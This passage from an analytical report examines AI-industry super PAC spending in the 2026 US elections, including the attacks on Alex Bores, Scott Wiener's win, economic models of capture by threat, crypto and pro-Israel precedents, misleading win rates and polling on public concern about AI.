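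The advertisements' political message depended on the audience. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also took opposite positions on Trump in their Texas advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in Illinois promised to fight Trump's administration and only occasionally alluded to their industries. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the committees' generic names also hid their connection to AI.

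Some attacks were also unrelated to AI regulation. Some of Think Big's advertisements accused Bores of enabling deportations because he had once worked for Palantir, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of the network's donors.

Public First's early campaigns were closer to its cause. The Spokesman-Review described plans to praise Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican running for governor, for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, for supporting chip export controls. Neither message was about catastrophic risk. In Florida, both networks supported the same candidate for governor, the Republican Byron Donalds. Jenkins reports that Leading the Future pledged him $5 million, while Public First's advertisements cited his apparent opposition to preemption.

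The networks chose these messages to win votes, and they were probably right that immigration or Trump would sway more people than AI policy. But a voter who saw only the "MAGA warrior" advertisement had no reason to think AI was an issue in the race, so the outcome of such a race is very weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

### Whether Public First's candidates serve Anthropic

In October 2026, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Zhou (2026) noted in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this could be more than his opponent Connie Chan's entire campaign had, excluding independent spending. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports such candidates because their policies would help its business.

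The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law that requires them costs it little and may cost a less prepared rival more. The company also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. A legislator whose campaign benefited from millions of dollars in spending may hesitate to annoy the people who paid for it.

Anthropic replies that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that they should leave smaller developers alone. In July it went further and asked for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. Those powers could hurt Anthropic badly, but a rule that burdens a company can still help it if it burdens competitors more.

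Public First's founders talk mostly about their cause. Carson said every dollar sent the message that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Stewart said that protecting children, workers and national security was not partisan. Both statements give reasons to support the group's policies, but neither addresses what Anthropic might gain from them.

Wiener's best defense is his record. He wrote SB 1047 more than a year before Public First existed, and Anthropic pressed him to weaken it. The limits he now wants on computing power and self-improving AI would restrict Anthropic's main business. Bores also got the RAISE Act through the legislature five months before Public First launched. The group seems to have found champions who already agreed with it, rather than paying anyone to change their mind. A strict bill that Anthropic opposed would be a much better test,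 but nobody can know yet how they would vote on one.

The same question applies to Leading the Future's candidates. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and could profit from lighter rules, but those candidates rarely had to explain the connection because the advertisements didn't mention it. Their support was also less concentrated. Public First's super PACs spent 56% of their money on Bores, while Leading the Future spent at most 14% of its total on any one candidate. This makes it easier to portray Bores as beholden to the network that backed him, whatever he believes.

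### What the filings leave out

Filings are the best evidence about money in these campaigns, but they have large gaps. Donors to Public First Action and Build American AI can stay anonymous. Leading the Future's filings also show little about who did the work. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the center's FEC complaint, which accuses Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide whom they paid. More than 90% of their spending went to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Sledge found that by October Leading the Future's network had routed more than $30 million through such companies.

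Lobbying appears in separate reports, which list sums and subjects but not what lobbyists said. A company can also lobby through a trade group. Meta lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, both of which opposed SB 53, among the associations it worked with in 2025. Meta says that membership does not mean it endorses a group's positions. There is no evidence that it asked either group to fight the bill, though the official list of opponents would not show such a request.

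Private threats leave even less evidence, because a super PAC has to report an advertisement against a legislator but nobody has to report a phone call warning of one. *The Influence Machine* repeats a claim from people who work on AI policy in Washington that members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. The claim is third-hand and names no member, and campaign finance filings could not confirm or disprove it.

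## How a threat of campaign spending can silence legislators

A legislator considering an AI bill has to think about what a super PAC could spend against her. If she drops the idea, the super PAC spends nothing, and its influence on her doesn't appear in campaign finance filings. Economists have modeled this kind of influence, and their work suggests that campaign spending totals can understate an industry's power. Showing that a threat of spending has actually deterred AI legislation is much harder than modeling how it could.

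### Influence without spending

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants to be reelected and a pressure group that can harass her but never pays her. The best policy for the public changes with events. Without the group, the wish for reelection alone leads her to choose the best policy every time. With the group, she chooses it only in some situations, so even an honest and able leader may adopt a bad policy or put off a needed reform.

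Appointing people who refuse bribes does not solve this problem. In an interview with ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Di Tella recalled good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. Reformers who took on powerful interests faced smear campaigns or long lawsuits, and their parties often left them to face these attacks alone. In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) added bribes to the model and concluded that punishment also discourages capable people from entering politics. Some of the harm from a threat may therefore be that good candidates never run.

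*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models the threat in an election between two candidates who care only about winning. One interest group wants a policy that voters dislike, such as a subsidy for its industry. A candidate loses votes by promising to support the policy, but campaign money wins votes. The group moves first and announces what it will pay each candidate, which can depend on what both of them promise. It can therefore warn a candidate that it will fund her opponent if she refuses to support the policy.

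A candidate in this position gives in to the group until doing so would lose her as many votes as the opponent's extra money would. Suppose the group can give one candidate at most *m*. In the paper's simplest version, which measures money and policy in the same units, both candidates in a close race support the policy up to level *m*, and the group pays neither of them. In a lopsided race, the group concentrates on the favorite, who receives *m* and supports the policy up to 2*m*, half in return for the money and half to keep the same amount from going to her opponent.

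In another example from the paper, a group pays the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. She gives the group as much support as she would for $12,000 without the threat. The weaker candidate also offers support worth $8,000, because the group could otherwise raise its payment to the stronger candidate from $2,000 to $10,000. Campaign finance filings would show only the $2,000 payment.

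American sugar producers gained about $1 billion from federal protection in 1998 but contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Their political committees held another $800,000 in reserve. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that if the stronger candidate in each of the 435 House races feared the industry would spend the whole reserve against them, the threats would add up to $348 million. This total counts the same $800,000 hundreds of times, which is reasonable only if very few candidates defy the industry at once.

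Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. As it predicts, committees that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close contests. But a committee that only wanted the goodwill of future winners would behave in much the same way. The data cannot show threats, and Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit ones are hard to document.

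Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe a rival view, in which groups spend little because contributions are only loosely connected to who wins or how legislators decide, and so give donors little leverage. Chamon and Kaplan think groups can spend little because threats are so effective. Low totals in the filings are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which is right.

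The iceberg model also differs from the AI fight in important ways. It has one interest group, whereas Public First can counter Leading the Future. It covers only general elections, not primaries, where, according to the paper, groups often punish incumbents. It also assumes that candidates believe the threat, but a real super PAC may have to attack someone first to be believed. Molly White expected the winning side in the Bores race to use its victory as "sort of a threat towards other candidates", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

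The model predicts that the 2010 court rulings allowing unlimited independent spending increased the influence of special interests, because these groups could then threaten to spend much more. Visible spending could still go up or down.

### A legislator's calculation

A simple rule, much cruder than either model, shows what a legislator has to weigh. She stays silent if

*p* × *d* × *V* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that a hostile group targets her, *d* is the resulting fall in her chance of reelection, *V* is the value she puts on keeping her seat, and *B* is the value she puts on leading the bill.

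In a hypothetical example, a legislator values her seat at 100 points. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a super PAC will target her, and that an attack would cut her chance of reelection by 15 percentage points. Her expected loss is 0.20 × 0.15 × 100, or 3 points. She stays silent if leading the bill is worth 2 points to her, while a colleague facing the same risk who values it at 5 points goes ahead.

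The 2 points are low because most bills die, and a legislator gets little from writing one that nobody votes on. A modest threat can therefore stop her without making defeat likely. In this example, it adds only a 3% risk of losing her seat.

The rule also fits some of the champions. Romney was retiring, so he had no seat to protect and *V* was zero. Hawley won't face voters until 2030, which keeps *d* low. A friendly super PAC can also lower *d*. If the legislator expected enough help to cut the damage from 15 percentage points to 5, her expected loss would fall to 1 point and she would lead the bill.

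An attack can even help its target. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If the attacks raised his chances, *d* was negative for him. But a legislator who holds a safe seat doesn't need a national profile, so she would be unwise to count on the same effect.

### How many champions a budget can threaten

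Suppose a super PAC has $100 million for attacks and spends $8 million on each target, about what Think Big spent against Bores. It can afford to attack twelve legislators. If it chooses them at random from everyone who leads a bill, the risk to each champion falls as the number of champions grows. The other illustrative numbers in the table are unchanged: a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of reelection, a seat worth 100 points and a bill worth 2.

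| Legislators leading bills | Chance of an attack on each | Expected loss | What each prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 100% | 15 points | Silence |
| 60 | 20% | 3 points | Silence |
| 90 | 13% | 2 points | Indifferent |
| 240 | 5% | 0.75 points | Leading a bill |

A hundred legislators with these values could all stay silent or all lead bills, and either outcome would be stable. A legislator who expects the others to hold back expects to be attacked, so she holds back too, but if she expects them to lead bills, the risk is small enough to take. The threat is strongest against whoever moves first, so legislators have good reason to announce bills together.

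A real super PAC would choose its targets deliberately, favoring authors of bills over cosponsors and people in primaries it might win. It could also attack more people where advertising is cheaper than in Manhattan. The twelve targets are therefore a rough guide, and a prominent champion in a crowded primary should assume a higher risk than average.

Leading the Future also had less to spend than the example assumes. Its main committee held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after passing $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That would have paid for three attacks on the scale of the one against Bores and most of a fourth, but only if the network had stopped supporting its allies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts AI donors' total donations at more than $180 million, but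 that includes Anthropic's money, which supports the other side.

However, donors can add to a budget. Bores compared the network's $100 million to a venture capital investment, telling NOTUS that the donors' "returns could be trillions". If he is right, and the donors believe the attacks work, they could pay for many more than twelve and still consider the money well spent.

### What advertising can do to a vote

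Research on campaigns gives legislators more reason to fear an attack in a primary than in a general election. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that, on average, these had no effect on whom people chose in general elections, but they did find that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so the evidence on television is weaker.

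Television advertising seems to move some votes. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied American elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. The effects may not last, though. In a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied the timing and amount of a candidate's television advertising. Support for him rose strongly and then faded quickly.

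A late attack in a low-profile primary is therefore the most dangerous kind, at least if nobody answers it. None of these studies isolates the effect of a multimillion-dollar super PAC attack in one House primary, so the 15 percentage points in the example are a guess. Legislators also have to guess, and a cautious one may fear an attack more than the evidence justifies.

### Fairshake and the crypto precedent

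The crypto industry's Fairshake network, the model for Leading the Future, spent $130 million on congressional races in 2024, according to Quartz. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a New Yorker report in which a former employee of Coinbase, the exchange that provides most of Fairshake's money, said the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

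Fairshake's first prominent target was Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate. Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024) describes how the crypto industry spent $10 million to defeat her in the March 2024 primary and then presented her loss as a warning to other candidates. But Porter finished third with about 15% of the vote, some 16 points short of reaching the general election, and Fairshake's spending is unlikely to account for that whole gap. The winner, Adam Schiff, also had help from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, which gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting him, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*.

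Fairshake put far more into the Ohio Senate race, where the Democratic incumbent was Sherrod Brown, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. The Nation (2026) reports that Fairshake spent $40.1 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Brown lost by less than 4 points. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so Brown could easily have lost without any crypto money. Whatever the cause, other legislators could still see his defeat as a warning, because a powerful committee chairman had crossed the industry and lost his seat.

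Congress became friendlier to the crypto industry. In July 2025 members of both parties passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, whom Fairshake's network had supported with about $10 million each. Their votes could reflect gratitude, fear or agreement with the bill. Congress may also have become friendlier because Republicans had taken control of the Senate.

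In May 2026, Democrats on the Banking Committee voted 9–2 against the industry's next big bill, on how to regulate digital assets, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Fairshake then had $165 million and had not said whether it would oppose Brown, who was running again. Republicans were furious about the delay, but one possible reason for it, under the model, is that an undecided group can still threaten one candidate and offer help to the other.

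At one point in the 2026 cycle, crypto committees held $221 million and had spent only $3 million, White found. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group, grades politicians on the industry's issues and planned to judge sitting members mainly on two votes, according to Semafor. A legislator can use such grades to work out in advance which votes would count against her, without anyone threatening her privately.

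### The primaries of Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush

Pro-Israel spending is a closer precedent for the Bores case because the money went into Democratic primaries in safe seats. In 2024 the United Democracy Project, AIPAC's super PAC, spent about $15 million to unseat Jamaal Bowman of New York and about $8.5 million to unseat Cori Bush of Missouri. Both had sharply criticized Israel's war in Gaza. Bowman lost by about 17 points and Bush by less than 6. The super PAC's advertisements mostly left out Israel and attacked the two for votes such as those against President Biden's infrastructure law.

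Both incumbents also had other weaknesses. Bowman had pleaded guilty to setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, and federal prosecutors were investigating Bush's campaign spending on security. Fairshake also spent money against both, so two groups could claim credit for the same defeats. Money probably mattered more in Bush's race, which was closer.

These defeats did not stop other Democrats from criticizing Israel. In November 2024, no more than 19 senators voted to block any one arms sale to Israel. In July 2025, 27 members of the Democratic caucus voted to block one. This is an imperfect test of whether the defeats intimidated legislators, because senators have longer terms than House members and the war had turned many Democratic voters against Israel's government. The votes still suggest that a threat is less effective when staying silent would also lose votes. Crypto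 donors rarely faced that problem, because few voters chose a candidate based on crypto policy.

### Evidence of deterrence on AI

No legislator or staff member appears to have said publicly that they dropped a bill on frontier AI because they feared a super PAC. The available evidence is weaker. People who work on AI policy have relayed claims that members of Congress were being warned about super PAC spending. Hochul also weakened the RAISE Act while Leading the Future was attacking its sponsor, though she had other reasons.

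Opponents of the industry make a broader accusation. Hawley told Quartz that AI companies "flood the zone with money" and lobbyists, as he said social media companies had done, and called their influence in Congress "quite significant". He is well placed to observe that influence, but he was describing other people's behavior. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, predicted in The Texas Tribune in April 2026 that the spending would "certainly have an effect" on how members voted, though most of the money had not yet gone out.

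Pressure from the White House is much better documented. In early 2026 the White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes a complaint that a mid-session White House memo caused enough confusion to "doom" a state bill. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill backed by Governor DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. These cases show that pressure can stop a bill, but it came from a president rather than from campaign money.

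Legislators can also change their positions without a threat from a super PAC. Ted Lieu sounded alarmed about the most advanced AI systems in 2023, then said in 2024 that he was not convinced Congress had to crack down on them. Lobbying by technology companies and investors had grown in the meantime, but Leading the Future did not yet exist. Lobbyists may have persuaded Lieu, he may have learned more about the technology, or both. Whatever changed his mind did not silence him permanently, since he later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

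Some politicians say openly that the money does not frighten them. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that after Leading the Future and Meta's committees launched, Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, promised to continue their work on AI. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the Utah Senate and won in June 2026. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed much stricter AI rules than Bores had and told The New Republic that he was "just not afraid" of such groups. These statements show that the threat does not silence everyone, but not how many others it has silenced, because a legislator who has given in is unlikely to say so publicly.

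It is hard to tell whether a threat silenced a legislator, even for someone with access to the people involved. A staff member may have advised against a bill in a conversation that nobody recorded. The legislator may not know how much the threat influenced her. She also has a reason to hide its influence, because it is less embarrassing to say she ran out of time than to admit she was afraid of the advertisements.

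A better test would compare legislators who were interested in AI before November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as its target. If the threat worked, those who faced a competitive primary should have introduced fewer strict AI bills afterwards than similar colleagues who did not. This test might still miss some of the effect, because a legislator can also respond by changing a bill's contents. Leading the Future says it supports candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". A cautious sponsor could add preemption or remove a licensing rule and still introduce the bill, and so would not be counted among the legislators who stayed silent.

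## What the 2026 election results show

The 2026 elections offer little evidence that championing limits on frontier AI costs legislators their seats. Alex Bores lost his New York primary after Leading the Future attacked him heavily. But Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress, and most candidates backed by AI money in competitive general elections lost. Very few of these races tested a champion of AI limits, though, and a national swing to the Democrats influenced almost all of the others.

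### Races with a champion or large sums of AI money

The table lists the two champions' races, along with competitive general elections in which AI groups spent more than $1 million over the whole cycle. Most of the general-election figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Positions on AI | Result | Type of contest |
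|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Bores; about $18 million for him | Bores wrote the RAISE Act and Micah Lasher cosponsored it | Lasher won, 39% to 35% | Open seat, safe for Democrats |
| California 11th District | More than $3 million for Wiener | Wiener and Connie Chan both wanted AI regulation | Wiener won | Open seat, two Democrats |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) attacked data centers | Andrews won, 51.1% to 46.7% | Competitive |
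| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) wanted strict AI rules | El-Sayed won | Competitive |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Groups that want AI regulation backed Rutinel | Rutinel won | Competitive |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Leading the Future backed Moskowitz and Public First backed Singer | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% | Competitive |
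| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 against her later | An advertisement attacked Buckhout over her AI super PAC support | Don Davis (D) won, about 50.1% to 46.8% | Competitive |

Of these candidates, only Bores and Wiener had led the passage of a frontier AI law. El-Sayed came closest to testing strict AI rules in a competitive general election, since he had proposed tougher rules than Bores and still won. But he was not a sitting legislator, so he had no bill for the industry to punish him over. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative organization that spent the $1 million supporting Rogers, belongs to neither of the two big networks.

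### Wiener's race for Nancy Pelosi's seat

Pelosi's retirement gave San Francisco its first open House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi*. The top two candidates in California's June primary advance to the November election, regardless of party. Wiener came first, and Chan, a fellow Democrat on the city's Board of Supervisors, came second, according to ABC7's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026).

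Pelosi endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. She had opposed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but she could have preferred Chan for reasons unrelated to AI.

Gilman (2026), *AI was the hot new topic at San Francisco's first congressional debate*, reports that AI had become a central issue by the candidates' first debate on October 1, where they argued over how to regulate it. KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* describes them as agreeing that AI should be regulated but divided over the method. No candidate therefore represented voters who wanted Congress to leave the industry alone. At the time, Wiener was asking companies to slow down frontier development but did not support a complete pause.

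Public First Action's reported $3 million in October, a "stunning" gift according to the headline on Zhou's article, left Wiener open to the same criticism as Bores, that he would serve Anthropic. Voters who first heard of Wiener through an expensive advertisement might not know about his record, which counters that criticism.

*Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026) describes the race as hotly contested. But Chan conceded the day after the vote, saying she no longer saw a path to victory, according to *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026). California takes weeks to count its mail ballots, so her early concession suggests that Wiener had a comfortable lead.

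This race is better evidence than most because the swing against Republicans can't explain the result of a contest between two Democrats. It shows that a legislator can write the country's best-known AI safety law, accept help from an AI company's allies and still win, but not that voters chose him for that reason.

Wiener's win also complicates the usual explanations for Bores's loss. Both men wrote state AI laws and ran for open, safely Democratic seats with millions of dollars from Public First. In both races, the retiring member of Congress endorsed their opponent. Jerry Nadler's candidate won in Manhattan, but Pelosi's lost in San Francisco, so such an endorsement isn't decisive. Leading the Future spent almost all its attack money on Bores, and Wiener faced no comparable campaign, which fits the theory that the attacks caused Bores's defeat. But Wiener also faced only one opponent in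 November, while Bores had to beat a large field in a single round, and Chan and Lasher were different opponents. Two races are too few to show which of these differences explains the results.

### Darline Graham and Annie Andrews in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on a South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Its Republican committee, American Mission, and its data center committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Sataua. White reported $4.1 million the day after the election, and Citation Needed's later profile of the network put the total at $5.2 million. The support began before her primary runoff and continued through November.

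Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that Graham had received more than three times as much money from groups that promote AI as any other candidate in the country. He thought this was because the industry was desperate to keep allies as the public turned against it, not because Graham had been an outstanding supporter.

Andrews attacked data centers and called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 4.4 points in a state that rarely elects Democrats to the Senate. The nickname made Graham's donors a problem for her, and the AI money may have backfired, as the attacks on Bores may have done.

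But Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 and $171,000. A swing large enough to win Kansas could have won South Carolina without the nickname. Judging by the returns, the backlash could have given Andrews all of her margin or almost none of it.

The race also provides little evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk from AI. A voter can object to a data center raising her electricity bill without having any opinion on whether AI could kill thousands of people. Graham's defeat may make legislators more willing to criticize AI companies, but it gives them no particular reason to propose licensing or a pause.

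Democrats across the country made similar attacks. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two Democratic advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against those companies and published the count to persuade Democrats to keep attacking them. It argues that campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it. The count is good evidence that many campaigns thought the attacks would work, but it doesn't show that they did. The most common themes were living costs and corruption. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but the total doesn't show whether talk of catastrophe wins votes.

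### Why a high win rate can be misleading

Political networks often advertise their candidates' win rates. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. White checked this kind of claim against Tech Influence Watch, her database of spending by crypto and AI groups. She separated races with a clear or likely favorite from competitive ones. In general elections, she counted a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one side.

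| Fairshake's races | Wins | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 | 93 | 92% |
| All races, from Tech Influence Watch | 84 | 92 | 91% |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The two totals differ slightly, perhaps because a few races were still undecided. By either count, Fairshake won about nine in ten races overall but only slightly more than half of its 18 competitive ones, where picking sides by coin toss would win nine on average. Four-fifths of its races had a favorite, and its record in those came from backing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

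A win rate also counts a small contribution the same as a huge one. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. By contrast, crypto and AI super PACs spent only $5,000 supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from the Bronx, after his primary, having spent $2.8 million during it, according to White's *Election results*. His seat is solidly Democratic, so that $5,000 added a near-certain win to their November record.

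The same problem affects the primaries. Crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in 80 (91%) of the 88 seats where they spent money, failed in four and had mixed results in four. But only 72% of the money went to the winning side, which suggests that the groups did better in races where they spent less.

Even a win rate in competitive races does not measure the effect of the money. A group that backs slight favorites should win more than half the time even if its spending doesn't change any votes. When two groups support opposing candidates, as Leading the Future and Public First did in Florida's 25th District, one of them must win whether or not its spending mattered.

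### What a strong Democratic year explains

NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their largest total since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). In such a year, a group's win-loss record depends heavily on how many Republicans it supported.

Sataua and White together list eleven competitive general-election races where AI groups had spent money, sometimes only in the primary. AI groups supported ten of the Republicans in these races, and nine of them lost. The exception was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who had help from Public First and beat an independent. Evans, the Colorado Republican whom Public First opposed, also lost. Three Democrats benefited from the groups' spending, either directly or through attacks on their opponents, and all three won.

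Leading the Future won one of its four races on this list, and Public First won two of its four. A difference of one race is far too small to show that voters preferred one network's policies. Someone who knew nothing about AI and predicted that every Republican would lose would have been right in ten of the eleven races.

Other large donors also did badly. Gioino (2026) reports in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Voters could therefore have rejected candidates backed by AI money without particularly disliking AI money.

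Sherrod Brown's two races in Ohio are the best illustration. Fairshake said crypto money helped defeat him in 2024. Crypto groups spent even more in 2026, over $64 million, to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. He faced a different opponent the second time, but he was still a well-known critic of the industry running in the same state. The national mood shifted in his favor between the two elections, and that explains both results better than the money does.

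White calculated on November 4 that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money spent against Brown in Ohio, so the total shows very little about how AI groups performed.

### How the AI networks read the results

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It has some grounds for this, since Leading the Future's biggest general-election bet failed and Wiener won. But Public First had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who won his primary but lost in November, and $857,000 on Singer in Florida. If Graham's defeat was a judgment on her donors, then those two defeats were also a judgment on Public First.

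Wiener's victory probably mattered more to Public First than its overall record. After the New York primary, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". It could make that claim after Wiener won in November, although he had been the front-runner since June and might have won without its money.

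Leading the Future had been subdued even after its apparent success in June. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework for AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it remarkable that the network did not celebrate. It had little reason to, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A group that wants to frighten other legislators would normally advertise its victory, so the network's restraint suggests that it saw the attack as a mixed result at best.

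The network has about $20 million left, enough for only two more attacks as large as the one on Bores unless its donors add more before the next primaries.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so he can't have based this on the November election results. He was criticizing a strategy that his company's president, Greg Brockman, had helped pay for, which makes the remark more credible than it would be from a rival. But he also had a reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign.

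Journalists mostly described the election as a defeat for the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centers played a part in key races and that super PACs friendly to AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. The claim about super PACs is correct, at least for competitive general elections. The claim about data centers is plausible, but the returns can't confirm it, because Democrats did well both where data centers were an issue and where they weren't.

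### What the returns show about retaliation

These results don't show that opponents of AI regulation can remove any legislator they choose. The one champion they attacked on a large scale lost by four points, and the nomination went to another supporter of regulation. Their favored candidate in South Carolina lost in the general election. A legislator who avoids AI bills because she believes the industry always wins is therefore mistaken.

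White makes a similar argument about crypto. She writes that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it, and that Brown's return gives them less to fear. But legislators in safe seats can learn almost nothing about their chances in a primary from a Republican's defeat in November.

The crypto industry's record in primaries is more relevant and less reassuring for champions. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64% of it supported winners. But they spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and she won the primary and the general election. They also failed to stop two House candidates, La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida, after spending more than $2 million on each race. Candidates can clearly survive heavy spending against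 them in a primary, though these three had not made AI limits their cause.

Both sides also retaliate against politicians who oppose them. Public First spent $600,000 opposing Evans, a sitting congressman, and he lost his seat. His loss alone isn't enough to conclude that Public First defeated him, just as Bores's loss isn't enough to conclude that Leading the Future defeated Bores. Bores faced a well-connected favorite, and Evans was a Republican in a terrible year for his party.

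There was only one attack on this scale in 2026, and it would take many more races to estimate how much a large attack reduces a champion's chance of winning. If an attack lowered a candidate's chance from 50% to 35%, a standard sample-size calculation suggests that a researcher who looked only at wins and losses would need about 170 attacked champions, and as many similar candidates whom nobody attacked, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Using vote shares and repeated polls would reduce that number, but one case would still be too few.

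Nor can the returns show how many legislators gave up an AI bill to avoid an attack and then won easily.

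## What voters say about AI risk, and what they vote on

Surveys show that most Americans are worried about AI and want stricter rules, but very few choose a candidate for that reason. Pollsters measure concern, support for a particular rule, and salience (how much the issue affects people's votes) separately. If a poll finds that 70% of people are worried, a legislator can't tell from that figure how many of them would reward her for a bill.

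### How worried Americans are

Concern was high well before the events of 2026. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

The poll that comes closest to measuring concern about catastrophic risk is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults on September 24–27. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so these answers don't mean that 73% expect it.

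In the same poll, 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. The public's main fear is therefore closer to the one in Romney's framework, which dealt with terrorists and hostile states, than to the loss of control that MIRI wanted him to add.

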